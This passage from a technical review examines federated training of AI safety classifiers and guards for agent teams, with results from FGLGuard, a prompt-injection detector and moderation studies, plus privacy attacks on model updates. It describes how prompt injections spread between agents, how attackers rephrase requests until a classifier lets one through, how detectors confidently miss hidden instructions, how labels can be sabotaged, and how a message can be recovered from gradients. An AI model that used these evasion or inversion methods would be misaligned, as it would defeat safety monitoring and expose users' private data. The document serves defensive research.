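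Ordinary federated training turns such a conflict into a compromise score. Suppose that deployments with a share a of the total weight label a text unsafe, and the others label it safe. With the usual loss for classifiers, the average loss for a score p is:

−a ln(p) − (1 − a) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = a. If a large deployment with 80% of the weight allows the text and two smaller ones forbid it, training pushes the score towards 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the shared classifier would allow the text in every deployment. The smaller deployments could lower their thresholds to 0.15, but would then flag every other text that scores at least 0.15.

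Separate scores for each category of harm, like those from Iris, give each deployment more control, provided that all deployments define the categories the same way. Qwen3Guard instead has a third label, "controversial", which each operator can count as safe or unsafe. In the Qwen Team's tests of the 8-billion-parameter version, counting it as safe rather than unsafe raised F1 from 68.8% to 81.3% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has a permissive policy. On the stricter Aegis dataset, the same change lowered F1 from 91.4% to 76.0%. So a deployment could lose more from the wrong policy setting than from many of the training choices discussed earlier.

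A guard can also read each deployment's written policy along with the text, an ability that *SafePyramid* (2026) tests with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. Because the policy is part of the input, two deployments can give the same text opposite labels without conflict. The model must be able to follow written rules, which probably excludes the smallest classifiers.

### What blocking hides

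When a classifier blocks a request, the guarded model never answers it, so nobody can tell from the log whether the answer would have been harmful. A mistaken block looks like a correct one unless the user complains or a moderator reads the request. If the deployment then labels every blocked request as unsafe and trains on those labels, the classifier learns to repeat its false positives. Attackers also rephrase their requests until one gets through, so the attacks in the unblocked traffic are the ones the classifier is worst at recognising.

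Deployments with different thresholds will therefore collect different data even if their users behave alike. Piet and colleagues' experiment doesn't capture this effect. It used a fixed set of prompts, so the detector's decisions couldn't change what users sent next.

Moderators can reduce the problem by reviewing random samples of both blocked and unblocked requests. A deployment can also run some blocked requests through the model privately and check the answers. Active monitoring needs something like this, since its first step covers only prompts the model has answered.

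### One judge, the same mistakes everywhere

A shared AI judge would apply the policy consistently across deployments, but it would also repeat its mistakes in all of them. Suppose ten equally weighted deployments see the same disguised attack, and moderators at two of them wrongly label it safe. Training pushes the shared classifier's score for the attack towards 0.8, so the classifier can still catch it. If all ten instead use one judge that labels the attack safe, training pushes the score towards 0.

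An image experiment by Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, supports this. They trained models across 20 clients and checked how often a model repeated a wrong label it hadn't trained on. Models repeated 4.9% of these wrong labels when each client made its own kinds of mistakes, and 13.0% with real human labels, where the same confusions recurred across clients.

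Using a different judge at each deployment may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Comparing the judges' answers won't reveal an error that they all share. Testing won't reveal it either if a judge with the same blind spot labels the test examples. Each deployment therefore needs some human-labelled examples that it keeps out of training. (The account of FGLGuard's results covers an audit of its labels.)

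### Training with wrong or missing labels

Researchers have developed many methods for federated training with wrong labels, mostly for images. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 methods and included one text task, sorting news articles into four topics. It gave 100 clients different shares of wrong labels, up to 40% or 80% depending on the test. FedAvg's F1 was between 59% and 63%, and the best method in each test improved on it by only two to five percentage points. FedProx, which wasn't designed for wrong labels, gained between 1.6 and 4.1 points. Several specialised methods did far worse than FedAvg, and none was best in every test.

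Peng and colleagues reported a larger gain on images. When 40% of each client's labels were wrong, FedAvg reached 72.8% accuracy and their method reached 87.8%. In their method, the clients split their data into two halves and together train one model on each half. Each model then checks the labels in the other half, which it can't have memorised. The clients then train a new model on all the labels, giving less weight to those that are probably wrong. The weighting accounted for 5.7 points of the gain, and the rest came from other changes, such as pretraining on unlabelled images.

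The weights also depend on each client's habits. For safe and unsafe labels, and leaving aside differences in how common unsafe content is, the calculation would be:

odds that an "unsafe" label is right = q / (1 − q) × P(labelled unsafe | unsafe) / P(labelled unsafe | safe)

Here q is the checking model's estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe. Suppose q is 0.3, and two deployments each correctly label 90% of unsafe texts. If the first wrongly labels 2% of safe texts as unsafe, its "unsafe" label has a 95% chance of being right. If the second wrongly labels 30% of them as unsafe, the chance is 56%.

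This calculation assumes that every text has one correct label. If the second deployment simply has a stricter policy, the method would treat that policy as a habit of making mistakes and give its labels less weight. Deployments would need to settle their policy differences before using it. (Deliberate mislabelling is a separate problem, discussed later.)

Some clients may have no labels at all. *SemiFL* (Diao, Ding and Tarokh, 2021) handles this case with a small labelled dataset on the server. The server trains the model on that dataset, the clients use the model to label their own data and then train on it, and the two steps alternate. For a safety classifier, the server could start with public examples, although they may look quite different from private traffic. *SemiFed* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) addresses clients with a few labels each, and accepts a predicted label only if several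 clients' models agree on it with high confidence.

That check would fail where all the models make the same mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors from two companies on instructions hidden in documents, and all three missed many that changed how a model responds, for example by making it reply in code. On the attacks they missed, the detectors were on average at least 99% confident that the text was harmless, so a rule based on agreement and confidence would have accepted many of those attacks as safe training examples.

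## What experiments with federated safety classifiers have found

Only a few groups have published tests of federated safety classifiers, and they simulated the federated training instead of running it across separate organisations. Two of the experiments concern language models. One tested FGLGuard, the small guard for teams of agents, and the other tested a detector for prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into a model's input to change its behaviour. The rest tested classifiers for hate speech and other social media posts, whose moderators are also short of labels and have similar reasons to keep data private.

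### How FGLGuard scores a team of agents

When agents work together, one can read a malicious instruction and pass it on in its own words, so the agent that finally acts may look innocent. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by treating the team as a graph, where each agent is a node with edges to the agents that receive its messages. A classifier looks for compromised agents in the graph, and the system then cuts their outgoing connections.

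Yu and colleagues kept this kind of classifier for FGLGuard but trained it federatedly. It scores an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, in four steps:

1. A ready-made text encoder turns every message into a list of 384 numbers.
2. Each agent starts with the average of its own messages from the last three rounds of conversation.
3. The classifier updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages, and then does so again. It learns during training how much weight to give each sender.
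4. A final layer turns each agent's numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

For AUROC, each episode gets the score of the agent that gives the final answer. To decide whether to block an answer, FGLGuard uses the highest score among that agent and the agents that send it messages. It asks for one rewrite of a blocked answer and refuses if the rewrite also scores too high.

The training labels describe whole episodes, so every agent in an unsafe episode is labelled unsafe, even if it did nothing wrong. This crude rule did not hurt performance. Labelling only the final agent gave an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.708 for labelling every agent.

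### Four operators with similar data

The main experiment used three datasets. For Agent-SafetyBench, Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 tasks with teams of four agents, all based on OpenAI's gpt-5-nano. R-Judge contains 568 recorded agent interactions with human labels. AgentDojo provided 239 episodes involving injected instructions, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The researchers kept 400, 113 and 47 episodes, respectively, for testing and divided the rest at random among four simulated clients. Training lasted 40 rounds, each with two passes through the local data, and took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

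The table shows the AUROC of each approach, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained only on synthetic attacks | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| Each client alone (average) | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| G-Safeguard, retrained on pooled data | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| Federated, with FedAvg | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
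| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

The first row is good evidence for retraining on recent examples from real use. G-Safeguard was nearly perfect on the kind of synthetic attack it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.999, but little better than guessing on Agent-SafetyBench. Retraining the same type of classifier on Agent-SafetyBench episodes raised its score there by 0.18, far more than any choice of federated method.

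Clients also scored higher training together than alone, by 0.06 to 0.13 with FGLGuard and by 0.04 to 0.09 with plain FedAvg. Each client had only a quarter of the training data, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of more examples of the same kind.

Model size alone did not make up for the lack of this training. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, used as supplied, scored 0.574, 0.572 and 0.431. However, it was built to recognise harmful text, and many of these episodes are unsafe because of what an agent did with its tools.

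The Agent-SafetyBench figures depend on an AI judge, which labelled both the training and the test episodes. Yu and colleagues had another model, gpt-5, relabel samples of 100 episodes. Agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges each called half the episodes unsafe, a kappa of 0.4 would mean they agreed on 70% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

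The ranking of the guards that Yu and colleagues compared did not change under the second judge, which is somewhat reassuring. But 0.726 is better read as agreement with the first judge than as accuracy. R-Judge and AgentDojo don't have this problem, but their test sets are much smaller.

### Did federated training beat pooled training?

Yu and colleagues conclude that FGLGuard did better than pooled training on all three datasets. That would be surprising, since a pooled model can learn from every client's examples. The most likely explanation is that the two rows of the table differ in more than where the data was stored.

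Yu and colleagues say that G-Safeguard builds its description of an agent from the agent's incoming edges, so it has no description of an agent that receives no messages. FGLGuard starts from the agent's own messages instead. Yu and colleagues say the two classifiers have the same attention layers but that they added this starting point themselves, so the classifier in the pooled G-Safeguard row probably lacks it. The G-Safeguard paper is unclear about whether G-Safeguard uses an agent's own messages. Its equations give each node the agent's own message history, but its account of the experiments mentions message embeddings only as edges.

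The FedAvg result fits this explanation, since a better description of each agent would help every federated method in the same way. FedAvg used FGLGuard's classifier without the FedProx penalty and still beat pooled G-Safeguard on two of the three datasets.

With a single domain, the penalty is the only difference between FGLGuard and FedAvg, and it raised the R-Judge score by 0.045. FedProx was designed to limit client drift, but these clients had random shares of the same data and should have drifted little. The penalty may instead have kept the model from memorising a few hundred training examples. If so, a similar constraint could also help a pooled model, and the pooled model in the comparison should have been trained with one.

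Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The AgentDojo test set has about 18 unsafe episodes and 29 safe ones, or 522 unsafe-safe pairs, and FGLGuard's AUROC lead of 0.004 over pooled training amounts to about two of those pairs. With so few episodes, an AUROC near 0.68 has a standard error of roughly 0.08. On Agent-SafetyBench, where FGLGuard's lead was 0.031, a single run reported elsewhere in the same paper scored 0.704 instead of 0.726.

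In a cleaner test, both methods would use the same graphs, features and number of passes through the data. Yu and colleagues came close to this in their second experiment.

### Operators with different kinds of data

The second experiment had eight clients, two for each of four domains. The domains were the three datasets above and a set of synthetic tool attacks. Each domain contributed the same number of agents, so the number of episodes varied, with 250 from Agent-SafetyBench, 195 from R-Judge, 80 from AgentDojo and 125 synthetic ones. FGLGuard gave the domains equal weight in the average. The pooled model trained on the same graphs for the same number of passes.

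| Test data | Federated AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tool attacks | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.619 |

Federated training no longer has an advantage over pooled training. The two methods tied on two domains, federated training was slightly ahead on one, and pooled training was ahead by 0.03 on AgentDojo, where the small test set again makes the gap uncertain. This is still a good result for federated learning because it suggests that keeping the data separate did little to reduce performance, but it doesn't show that federated training is better.

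Both models were weak, however. An AUROC of 0.589 is close to guessing. Clients that trained alone in the first experiment averaged 0.584 on AgentDojo and 0.666 on Agent-SafetyBench, almost the same as the shared guard's 0.589 and 0.673. The shared guard may have made better use of fewer examples, since a lone client had about 400 Agent-SafetyBench episodes, compared with 125 for each client here. Even so, an operator concerned only with its own kind of traffic might gain little by joining with operators in other domains.

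A deployment would gain coverage of the other domains from federated training. Guards trained on a single domain averaged only 0.537 to 0.573 on the domains they hadn't seen. Because examples from one domain did little to protect another, a deployment that contributes none of its own is less likely to benefit. An attack caught by a small deployment is also less likely to prepare a large one for the same attack, at least where the two run very different systems. Sharing looks more promising within a domain, but nobody has tested this directly by giving one client an attack that the others lack.

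Differences in how operators connect their agents can have a similar effect. A guard trained on agents connected in a chain scored 0.874 on other chains but 0.559 on random networks. A guard trained on random networks generalized much better, scoring 0.849 on chains and 0.704 on random networks. A project could therefore benefit from clients with varied systems, or ask clients to rerun some tasks with different connections.

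### Clients with few or no unsafe examples

The random split in the first experiment gave every client a similar mix of safe and unsafe episodes. Yu and colleagues also tested four clients with increasingly skewed labels on Agent-SafetyBench. In the most extreme case, two clients had only safe episodes and two had only unsafe ones.

FedAvg's AUROC fell to 0.522 in that case, while FGLGuard reached 0.578. Clients training alone averaged 0.509, as expected of classifiers that had seen only one answer. Pooled training stayed between 0.69 and 0.71, because how the data is divided doesn't matter once it is combined. Yu and colleagues write that FGLGuard recovers most of this stability, but in this extreme case it closed only about a third of the gap between training alone and pooling.

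The loss was smaller with milder skew. In a test with eight clients, where 80% of each client's episodes had the same label, FGLGuard scored 0.667 and FedAvg scored 0.646. SCAFFOLD, which was designed to correct client drift, fell to 0.540 in a test with four clients, where only 60% of episodes shared a label.

Rare attacks are a harder problem. Between 38% and 53% of the test episodes in the three datasets are unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic. Yu and colleagues removed unsafe episodes until only 5% of all episodes were unsafe, with labels skewed across clients. The classifier caught 22% of the unsafe episodes at a false positive rate of at most 10%. In 1,000 episodes, that would mean catching 11 of 50 unsafe ones and raising up to 95 false alarms.

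Giving rare examples more weight in training, a common remedy for their scarcity, made detection much worse here. When each unsafe episode counted up to 19 times as much as a safe one, the share of unsafe episodes caught fell from 22% to 0.9%, because a handful of episodes dominated each client's training. Milder weighting at best matched ordinary training.

### Stopping attacks on live agents

Yu and colleagues also let FGLGuard block answers while agents worked on AgentDojo tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40.1% without a guard to 23.0% with FGLGuard, a relative reduction of 43%. AgentDojo's own program measured attack success, so this result doesn't depend on the disputed AI labels.

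A guard trained on pooled data reduced attack success to 26.2%, while four guards each trained on a single client's data averaged 31.7%. The four ranged from 15.9% to 39.8%, partly because some had thresholds that blocked almost nothing and others blocked indiscriminately. A guard that hadn't been trained on AgentDojo never blocked anything, because its threshold had risen to the maximum.

These figures come from one training seed. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate with FGLGuard runs from 18% to 28%, which excludes the unguarded rate but includes the pooled guard's 26.2%. So FGLGuard very probably stopped some attacks, but the live test can't show that it stopped more than pooled training would have.

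The effect on ordinary work is even less certain. Agents completed 57.5% of attack-free tasks without a guard, 50.0% with the pooled guard and 65.0% with FGLGuard. It is unclear why a guard would help agents finish harmless tasks. Rewriting might help, but in a separate test on Agent-SafetyBench only 6 of 74 rewritten answers passed the second check. All three percentages would fit a test of 40 tasks, in which case FGLGuard's apparent improvement over no guard would be three tasks.

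Tests on six general benchmarks give a better idea of the false alarms. Yu and colleagues first reset the threshold to allow FGLGuard to block 5% of harmless answers. It then blocked 0% to 5% of answers on each benchmark, and accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. A language model acting as the judge blocked 17% to 54%.

### A perfect score for both methods

The other experiment on language models is much smaller. In *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, Jayathilaka (2025) collected 509 prompts, some ordinary and some containing injected instructions, and kept 102 for testing. The other 407 went to three simulated clients. A ready-made encoder turned each prompt into numbers, and the clients trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates the two classes with a flat boundary. They combined their models with FedAvg over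 ten rounds.

The clients had very different data. About 90% of the first client's prompts were harmless, and about 90% of the third's were malicious. The paper describes the second client both as balanced and as 90% malicious. (The second description would make the whole training set about half malicious, like the test set, so it is probably the right one.)

Federated and pooled training both produced classifiers that labeled every test prompt correctly. Jayathilaka takes this as evidence that federation need not reduce accuracy, but acknowledges that the dataset is small and controlled.

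But a test on which both methods score 100% can't measure how much accuracy is lost through federation. That would require some prompts that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two kinds of prompt are so different that almost any boundary between them works, a badly placed boundary scores as well as a good one.

The sample is also too small to rule out error rates that would matter in practice. With no mistakes on 51 harmless prompts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 5.7% at the 95% confidence level, and the same limit applies to the false negative rate. One method could therefore have several times the other's error rate in deployment even though neither made a mistake in this test. The experiment does show that FedAvg can combine detectors from clients with badly skewed labels when the task is easy.

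### Moderators with a few labels each

Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, resembles a set of many small deployments. Each server has its own users, rules and moderators, who are usually volunteers. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) collected 219,577 posts from 50 of these servers and used them to test a system called FedMod.

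Each server trained a 172-million-parameter language model on just 128 labelled posts, in eight batches of 16. After each batch, it averaged its model with those of the two servers whose trending hashtags were most like its own, without using a central server.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The gains are relative to the score of a server that trained alone, so a 12.69% gain is an increase of about 0.08 in macro-F1.

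| Task | Alone | FedMod | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 | 12.69% |
| Posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 | 5.79% |
| Posts that need a content warning | 0.53 | 0.58 | 9.43% |

Choosing similar partners helped more than choosing random ones, which gave a gain of 9.52% on harmful posts and only 3.77% on content warnings. Having more partners also helped, mainly when labels were scarce. Going from two partners to ten improved harmful-post detection by 19.60% when each server had labelled 16 posts, but by only 4.22% when each had labelled 128.

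Zia and colleagues also tested some of the labelling problems described in the previous section. When they reversed a random quarter of the training labels, FedMod beat training on each server alone by 14.54%. Random mistakes differ from server to server, so averaging can cancel some of them.

Moderate differences in policy had little effect on scores. When half of the servers switched to a more tolerant definition of harm, the average score of the others fell by 2.73%, which could be due to chance. The researchers also gave some servers exactly opposite labels. With a quarter of the servers reversed, the average score of the rest fell by 8.21%, but they still did better than they would have by training alone. With half reversed, they would have done better alone. Real moderators would rarely disagree so completely, but a saboteur might reverse labels deliberately.

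Zia and colleagues compared FedMod only with training alone, so these results don't show what federation loses compared with pooling. Perspective API, an automated tool that scores how toxic a text seems, supplied the labels for the harmful-post task, so the models were learning to imitate that tool. Downloading the 714-megabyte model from two partners once a day, FedMod's default interval, would also use about 1.4 gigabytes of traffic per server each day, which would be a burden for some volunteers.

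*A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2024) used even fewer labels. Its four simulated clients represented groups targeted by hate speech in Afrikaans or Russian, and each client contributed at most 15 sentences. The researchers trained two language models, mBERT and the smaller Distil-mBERT, for five rounds. The table shows how much F1 changed for the four clients compared with training alone.

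| Sentences per client | mBERT | Distil-mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.05 to +0.11 | −0.14 to 0 |
| 9 | +0.02 to +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 15 | +0.02 to +0.15 | −0.11 to +0.05 |

Ye and colleagues' results are mixed, although they describe the improvement as consistent. Federated training was better in 14 of the 24 comparisons in the table, worse in eight and equal in two. Federated training with nine sentences helped every client, but with 15 it hurt three of the four clients using the smaller model. With so little data, a few unusual sentences can change a result, even when it is averaged over five runs.

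At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective API beat the best federated models on both Russian datasets, with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.81. It did badly on Afrikaans, which it doesn't support, and the federated models with 15 sentences per client mostly did better there. The case for federated training is stronger where existing classifiers perform poorly and local examples can improve on them.

Ye and colleagues also let each client keep part of the model local. On average, this brought almost no improvement, but it reduced the number of weights clients had to share.

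Earlier work on moderation showed the same broad pattern. In *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022), Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues trained a classifier for harmful tweets across 50 simulated users. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83, roughly 10% below pooled training, even though every user had the same proportion of harmful tweets.

Two years later, in *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification*, Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2024) trained separate models on four datasets and averaged their weights once. On each dataset, the best averaged model scored one to three points lower in F1 than a model trained only on that dataset. But the averaged models often did better than these single-dataset models on the other datasets, including ones that had contributed to the average. As in FGLGuard's test across domains, clients mainly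 gained better performance on data other than their own.

### Production use and nearby fields

No company is publicly known to have trained a production guard for language models with federated learning, though one may have done so unannounced, since companies often disclose little about how they train guards. OpenAI and Sangfor both describe retraining their own classifiers centrally. FGLGuard and Jayathilaka's detector appear to be the only published examples of federated guards for language models, and both remain experiments.

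Google's phone keyboard uses federated learning in production to predict the next word, an unusually convenient task because users supply the correct answer by typing it. The keyboard's success is therefore stronger evidence that the federated training process works than that it would be useful for safety classifiers.

Phishing detection is closer to AI safety classification. Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* presents a classifier for malicious web addresses that people could train without revealing what they had clicked on. The published results come from a simulation with ten clients, each with a random sample of about 83,000 addresses. The federated model reached 95.2% accuracy and a model trained on pooled data reached 98.4%, so the federated model made three times as many mistakes. But the federated model trained for only three rounds, with one pass through the local data in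 each, while the pooled model made 20 passes. Longer federated training might have closed much of the gap, though the gap might have been wider if the data had been less evenly divided among the clients.

Swift (2025), the network that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 financial institutions that combined federated learning with other privacy technologies. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. However, the model was trained on ten million artificial transactions, and the announcement gives no false positive rate or comparison with a model trained on pooled data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

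Five banks in Singapore have instead begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Where the rules permit it, pooling avoids the problems caused by skewed client data and makes errors much easier to investigate. Organisations considering a federated classifier should therefore first check whether they could share at least some of their examples.

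## What model updates reveal and how they are protected

Federated learning keeps logs local, but clients calculate their updates from those logs, so anyone who receives an update can try to infer what the logs contain. Keeping the raw text local therefore reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it. How much an update reveals depends on the model, how many examples the client used, and whether the recipient sees the update alone or combined with others.

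### Recovering a message from one gradient

The simplest case is a linear classifier like Jayathilaka's prompt-injection detector. It turns a message into a score as follows:

s = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the message, w is the list of weights, b is one extra weight called the bias, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The label y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. To train, the client calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss L changes with each weight. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient has two parts:

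∂L/∂w = (s − y) x

∂L/∂b = s − y

The first part is the message, x, multiplied by a single number, and the second part is that number. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly.

Suppose x counts how often the words "invoice", "insulin", "ignore" and "transfer" occur, and a message has the counts (0, 2, 1, 0). The classifier gives it a score of 0.3 and the client has labelled it unsafe, so s − y is −0.7. The client sends (0, −1.4, −0.7, 0) for the weights and −0.7 for the bias. The server divides the weight values by the bias value and recovers the counts, which show that the message contained "insulin" twice and "ignore" once. The minus sign on the bias also reveals the label. If x is an embedding instead of a word count, the server recovers the embedding, which can be almost as revealing as the text.

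A client that trains on many messages at once sends an update that mixes their contributions. Each message is weighted in proportion to how wrong its score was, so the messages most worth learning from are also the most exposed. Suppose that 99 harmless messages score 0.01 and a new attack, correctly labelled unsafe, scores 0.05. Each harmless message has a weight of 0.01 and the attack has a weight of −0.95, which is 95 times as large in magnitude.

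### Recovering text from larger models

An attacker can use gradient inversion to search for the messages behind an update from a whole deep network, where simple division doesn't work. The attacker makes up a message, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the message until that gradient matches the one in the update. *FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) considers a server that runs the training faithfully but analyses every update in this way. The search is easiest when an update comes from one training step on a few examples. It is harder with larger batches and more local steps, because many different sets of messages could have produced nearly the same update.

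The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, see a real but limited risk that training data could be reconstructed from model updates. According to the AEPD (2025) version of their joint paper on federated learning, reconstruction is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data.

Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker already has a message and wants to know whether a client trained on it. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually confident score suggests that the message was in the training data. Confirming this can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker already has the message. For example, if a clinic's classifier was trained on a particular person's message about self-harm, that person probably contacted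 the clinic about it.

An attacker may not need anyone's update, because the shared model can leak private data too. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, trained Llama language models on emails from the energy company Enron, using four clients over 60 rounds. One client, the attacker, received the shared model in every round like the others but never saw their updates. The attacker gave the model the first 80% of an email and had it write the rest.

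The table shows how often the result was almost identical to the real ending, meaning a score above 0.95 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

| Model size | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 13 billion | 0.4% | 2.0% |

These rates are low, but one or two emails in a hundred would be 10,000 to 20,000 in a log of a million messages, and each client had used its data only once. Guo and colleagues also checked by hand for names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates and links. In the best 30% of the 8-billion-parameter model's reconstructions, 44 of 118 such details were correct after 60 rounds, compared with 14 of 84 after three. However, the attacker already had most of each email, and the Enron emails have been public for about two decades, so the models may have seen some of them before.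 Both would make the figures higher than for private text.

Most of this could also happen with a model trained on pooled data. Federated learning adds the chance to compare successive versions of the model. Guo and colleagues' stronger attack favors words that became more likely since the previous round, which increased leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model by 13.4% in this test. (Their introduction gives 21.4%.)

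Leakage fell when the models learned less. With LoRA adapters, the two smaller models leaked little throughout training but fitted the training data poorly. The 13-billion-parameter model began to leak soon after training started. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced leakage but led to a poorer fit. Starting from a model with safety training reduced leakage but did not stop it.

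A safety classifier probably leaks less text than these models, which learned to write emails, because it outputs only a label and can't simply be prompted to finish someone's sentence. But clients can still attempt membership inference because they hold the classifier's full weights, and the server can still attempt gradient inversion.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation stops the server from reading individual updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The table shows this for the three deployments from the earlier averaging example. The large and medium deployments share the secret 5, the large and small ones share 3, and the medium and small ones share 7.

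| Deployment | Contribution | Masks | The server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.16 | +5 + 3 | 8.16 |
| Medium | 0.09 | −5 + 7 | 2.09 |
| Small | 0.05 | −3 − 7 | −9.95 |

The three received numbers add up to 0.30, the correct total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. A real protocol uses a fresh mask for every weight and modular arithmetic, which wraps around at a fixed limit, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the original. If a client disconnects halfway, its masks no longer cancel. To handle this, clients usually give one another pieces of their secrets beforehand, from which the remaining clients can work out the missing masks.

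Mia and Amini describe such protocols as slow and hard to scale to models with billions of parameters, which matters less for FGLGuard or a small adapter. Mia and Amini's system uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them. An authorised party then decrypts only the total. This takes more computation than plain averaging but, like secure aggregation, adds no noise to the result.

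Neither method would have stopped Guo and colleagues' attacker, who used only the shared model that every client receives.

### What a total from four clients gives away

A client can subtract its own contribution from the total. In the example, the large deployment can calculate that the other two contributed 0.14 between them. If the large and medium deployments share their contributions with each other, they can calculate that the small one contributed exactly 0.05. Any three clients in a group of four can expose the fourth in this way, but in a group of 10,000 it would take 9,999 clients to expose the remaining one.

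Even without collusion, the total can reveal one client's contribution. If a hospital is the only client whose messages mention insulin, then in the linear classifier above, the total gradient for that word comes from the hospital alone, because the other clients' gradients for it are zero. Four organisations that know one another's businesses could easily guess the source. They would also have many chances to do so, since the same four join every round, and when one is absent, the change in the total hints at what it usually contributes.

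### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, while differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can affect the result. Lee and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for any set of outcomes E:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

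Adding or removing one entry can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a message was in the training data can become at most 73% sure after seeing the result when ε = 1, 95% sure when ε = 3, and 99.8% sure when ε = 6. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attacks usually fall well short of them.

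Training achieves this in two steps. The first is clipping, which shortens any gradient g that is longer than a chosen bound C:

g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With C = 2, clipping shrinks the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (1.2, 1.6) and leaves a gradient of length 1 unchanged. The second step adds random noise to every number in the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping limits how much one entry can contribute to the sum, and the noise is large enough to obscure a contribution of that size.

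Either the server or the clients can add the noise. Leonidou and colleagues had the server add it, so the clients had to trust the server with their updates. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, each client added its own noise before sending anything, which removes the need for trust but puts more noise into the total. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each client adds only part of the noise. If four clients each add noise with half the required standard deviation, the noise in their total has the full standard deviation, and the server never has access to a lightly protected individual update.

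Every further training step on the same data reveals a little more about it, so a project has to keep a running total of ε, its privacy budget. The simplest method is to add up the ε of each step, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 give a total of at most 10. Lee and colleagues use more careful accounting, in which ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps roughly double it. Choosing clients at random in each round also lowers ε. In Leonidou and colleagues' 100-round runs with 628 users, a noise multiplier of 1.15 gave ε = 1.5 when about 23 users joined each round, while almost the same multiplier, 1.1, gave ε = 5 when about 66 joined.

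The privacy budget doesn't reset when a new version comes out. If a classifier retrains every month on the same logs at ε = 3, the total after a year is 36 by simple addition. A client can avoid this by using each message in only one update, but later updates then can't train on old examples. Trial runs to tune the training settings also use up the budget, which matters more once the search is automated.

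### A message, a user or a deployment

The definition compares datasets that differ in "one entry", and its meaning depends on what counts as an entry.

| Entry | What the guarantee hides | What can still show |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Whether a client trained on a particular message | The habits of a user who sent many messages |
| One user | Everything that one user sent | A wave of similar attacks on one deployment |
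| One deployment | Everything specific to that deployment's logs | Patterns common to several deployments |

A guarantee for single messages weakens quickly for people who send many. At ε = 0.5 per message, a user with 20 messages in the training data has a guarantee of only ε = 10. Lee and colleagues protected single examples, while Leonidou and colleagues protected users, since each of their clients stood for one person. An ε of 5 in one study and 6 in the other are therefore not comparable. A vendor that quotes an ε without saying whether it covers a message, a user or a deployment tells its customers very little about their protection. A bank that doesn't want its competitors to learn about an attack on its systems needs a guarantee that covers whole deployments.

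### Noise for four clients and for 10,000

To protect whole deployments, the server clips each client's update to length C and adds noise with standard deviation σC to each weight in the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of clients, n, reduces the noise in the average to σC / n per weight. If the clients don't trust the server and each add the full noise themselves, the average contains noise of σC / √n per weight. The table assumes that C and σ are both 1.

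| | 4 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per weight, added once to the sum | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Noise per weight, added by every client | 0.5 | 0.01 |
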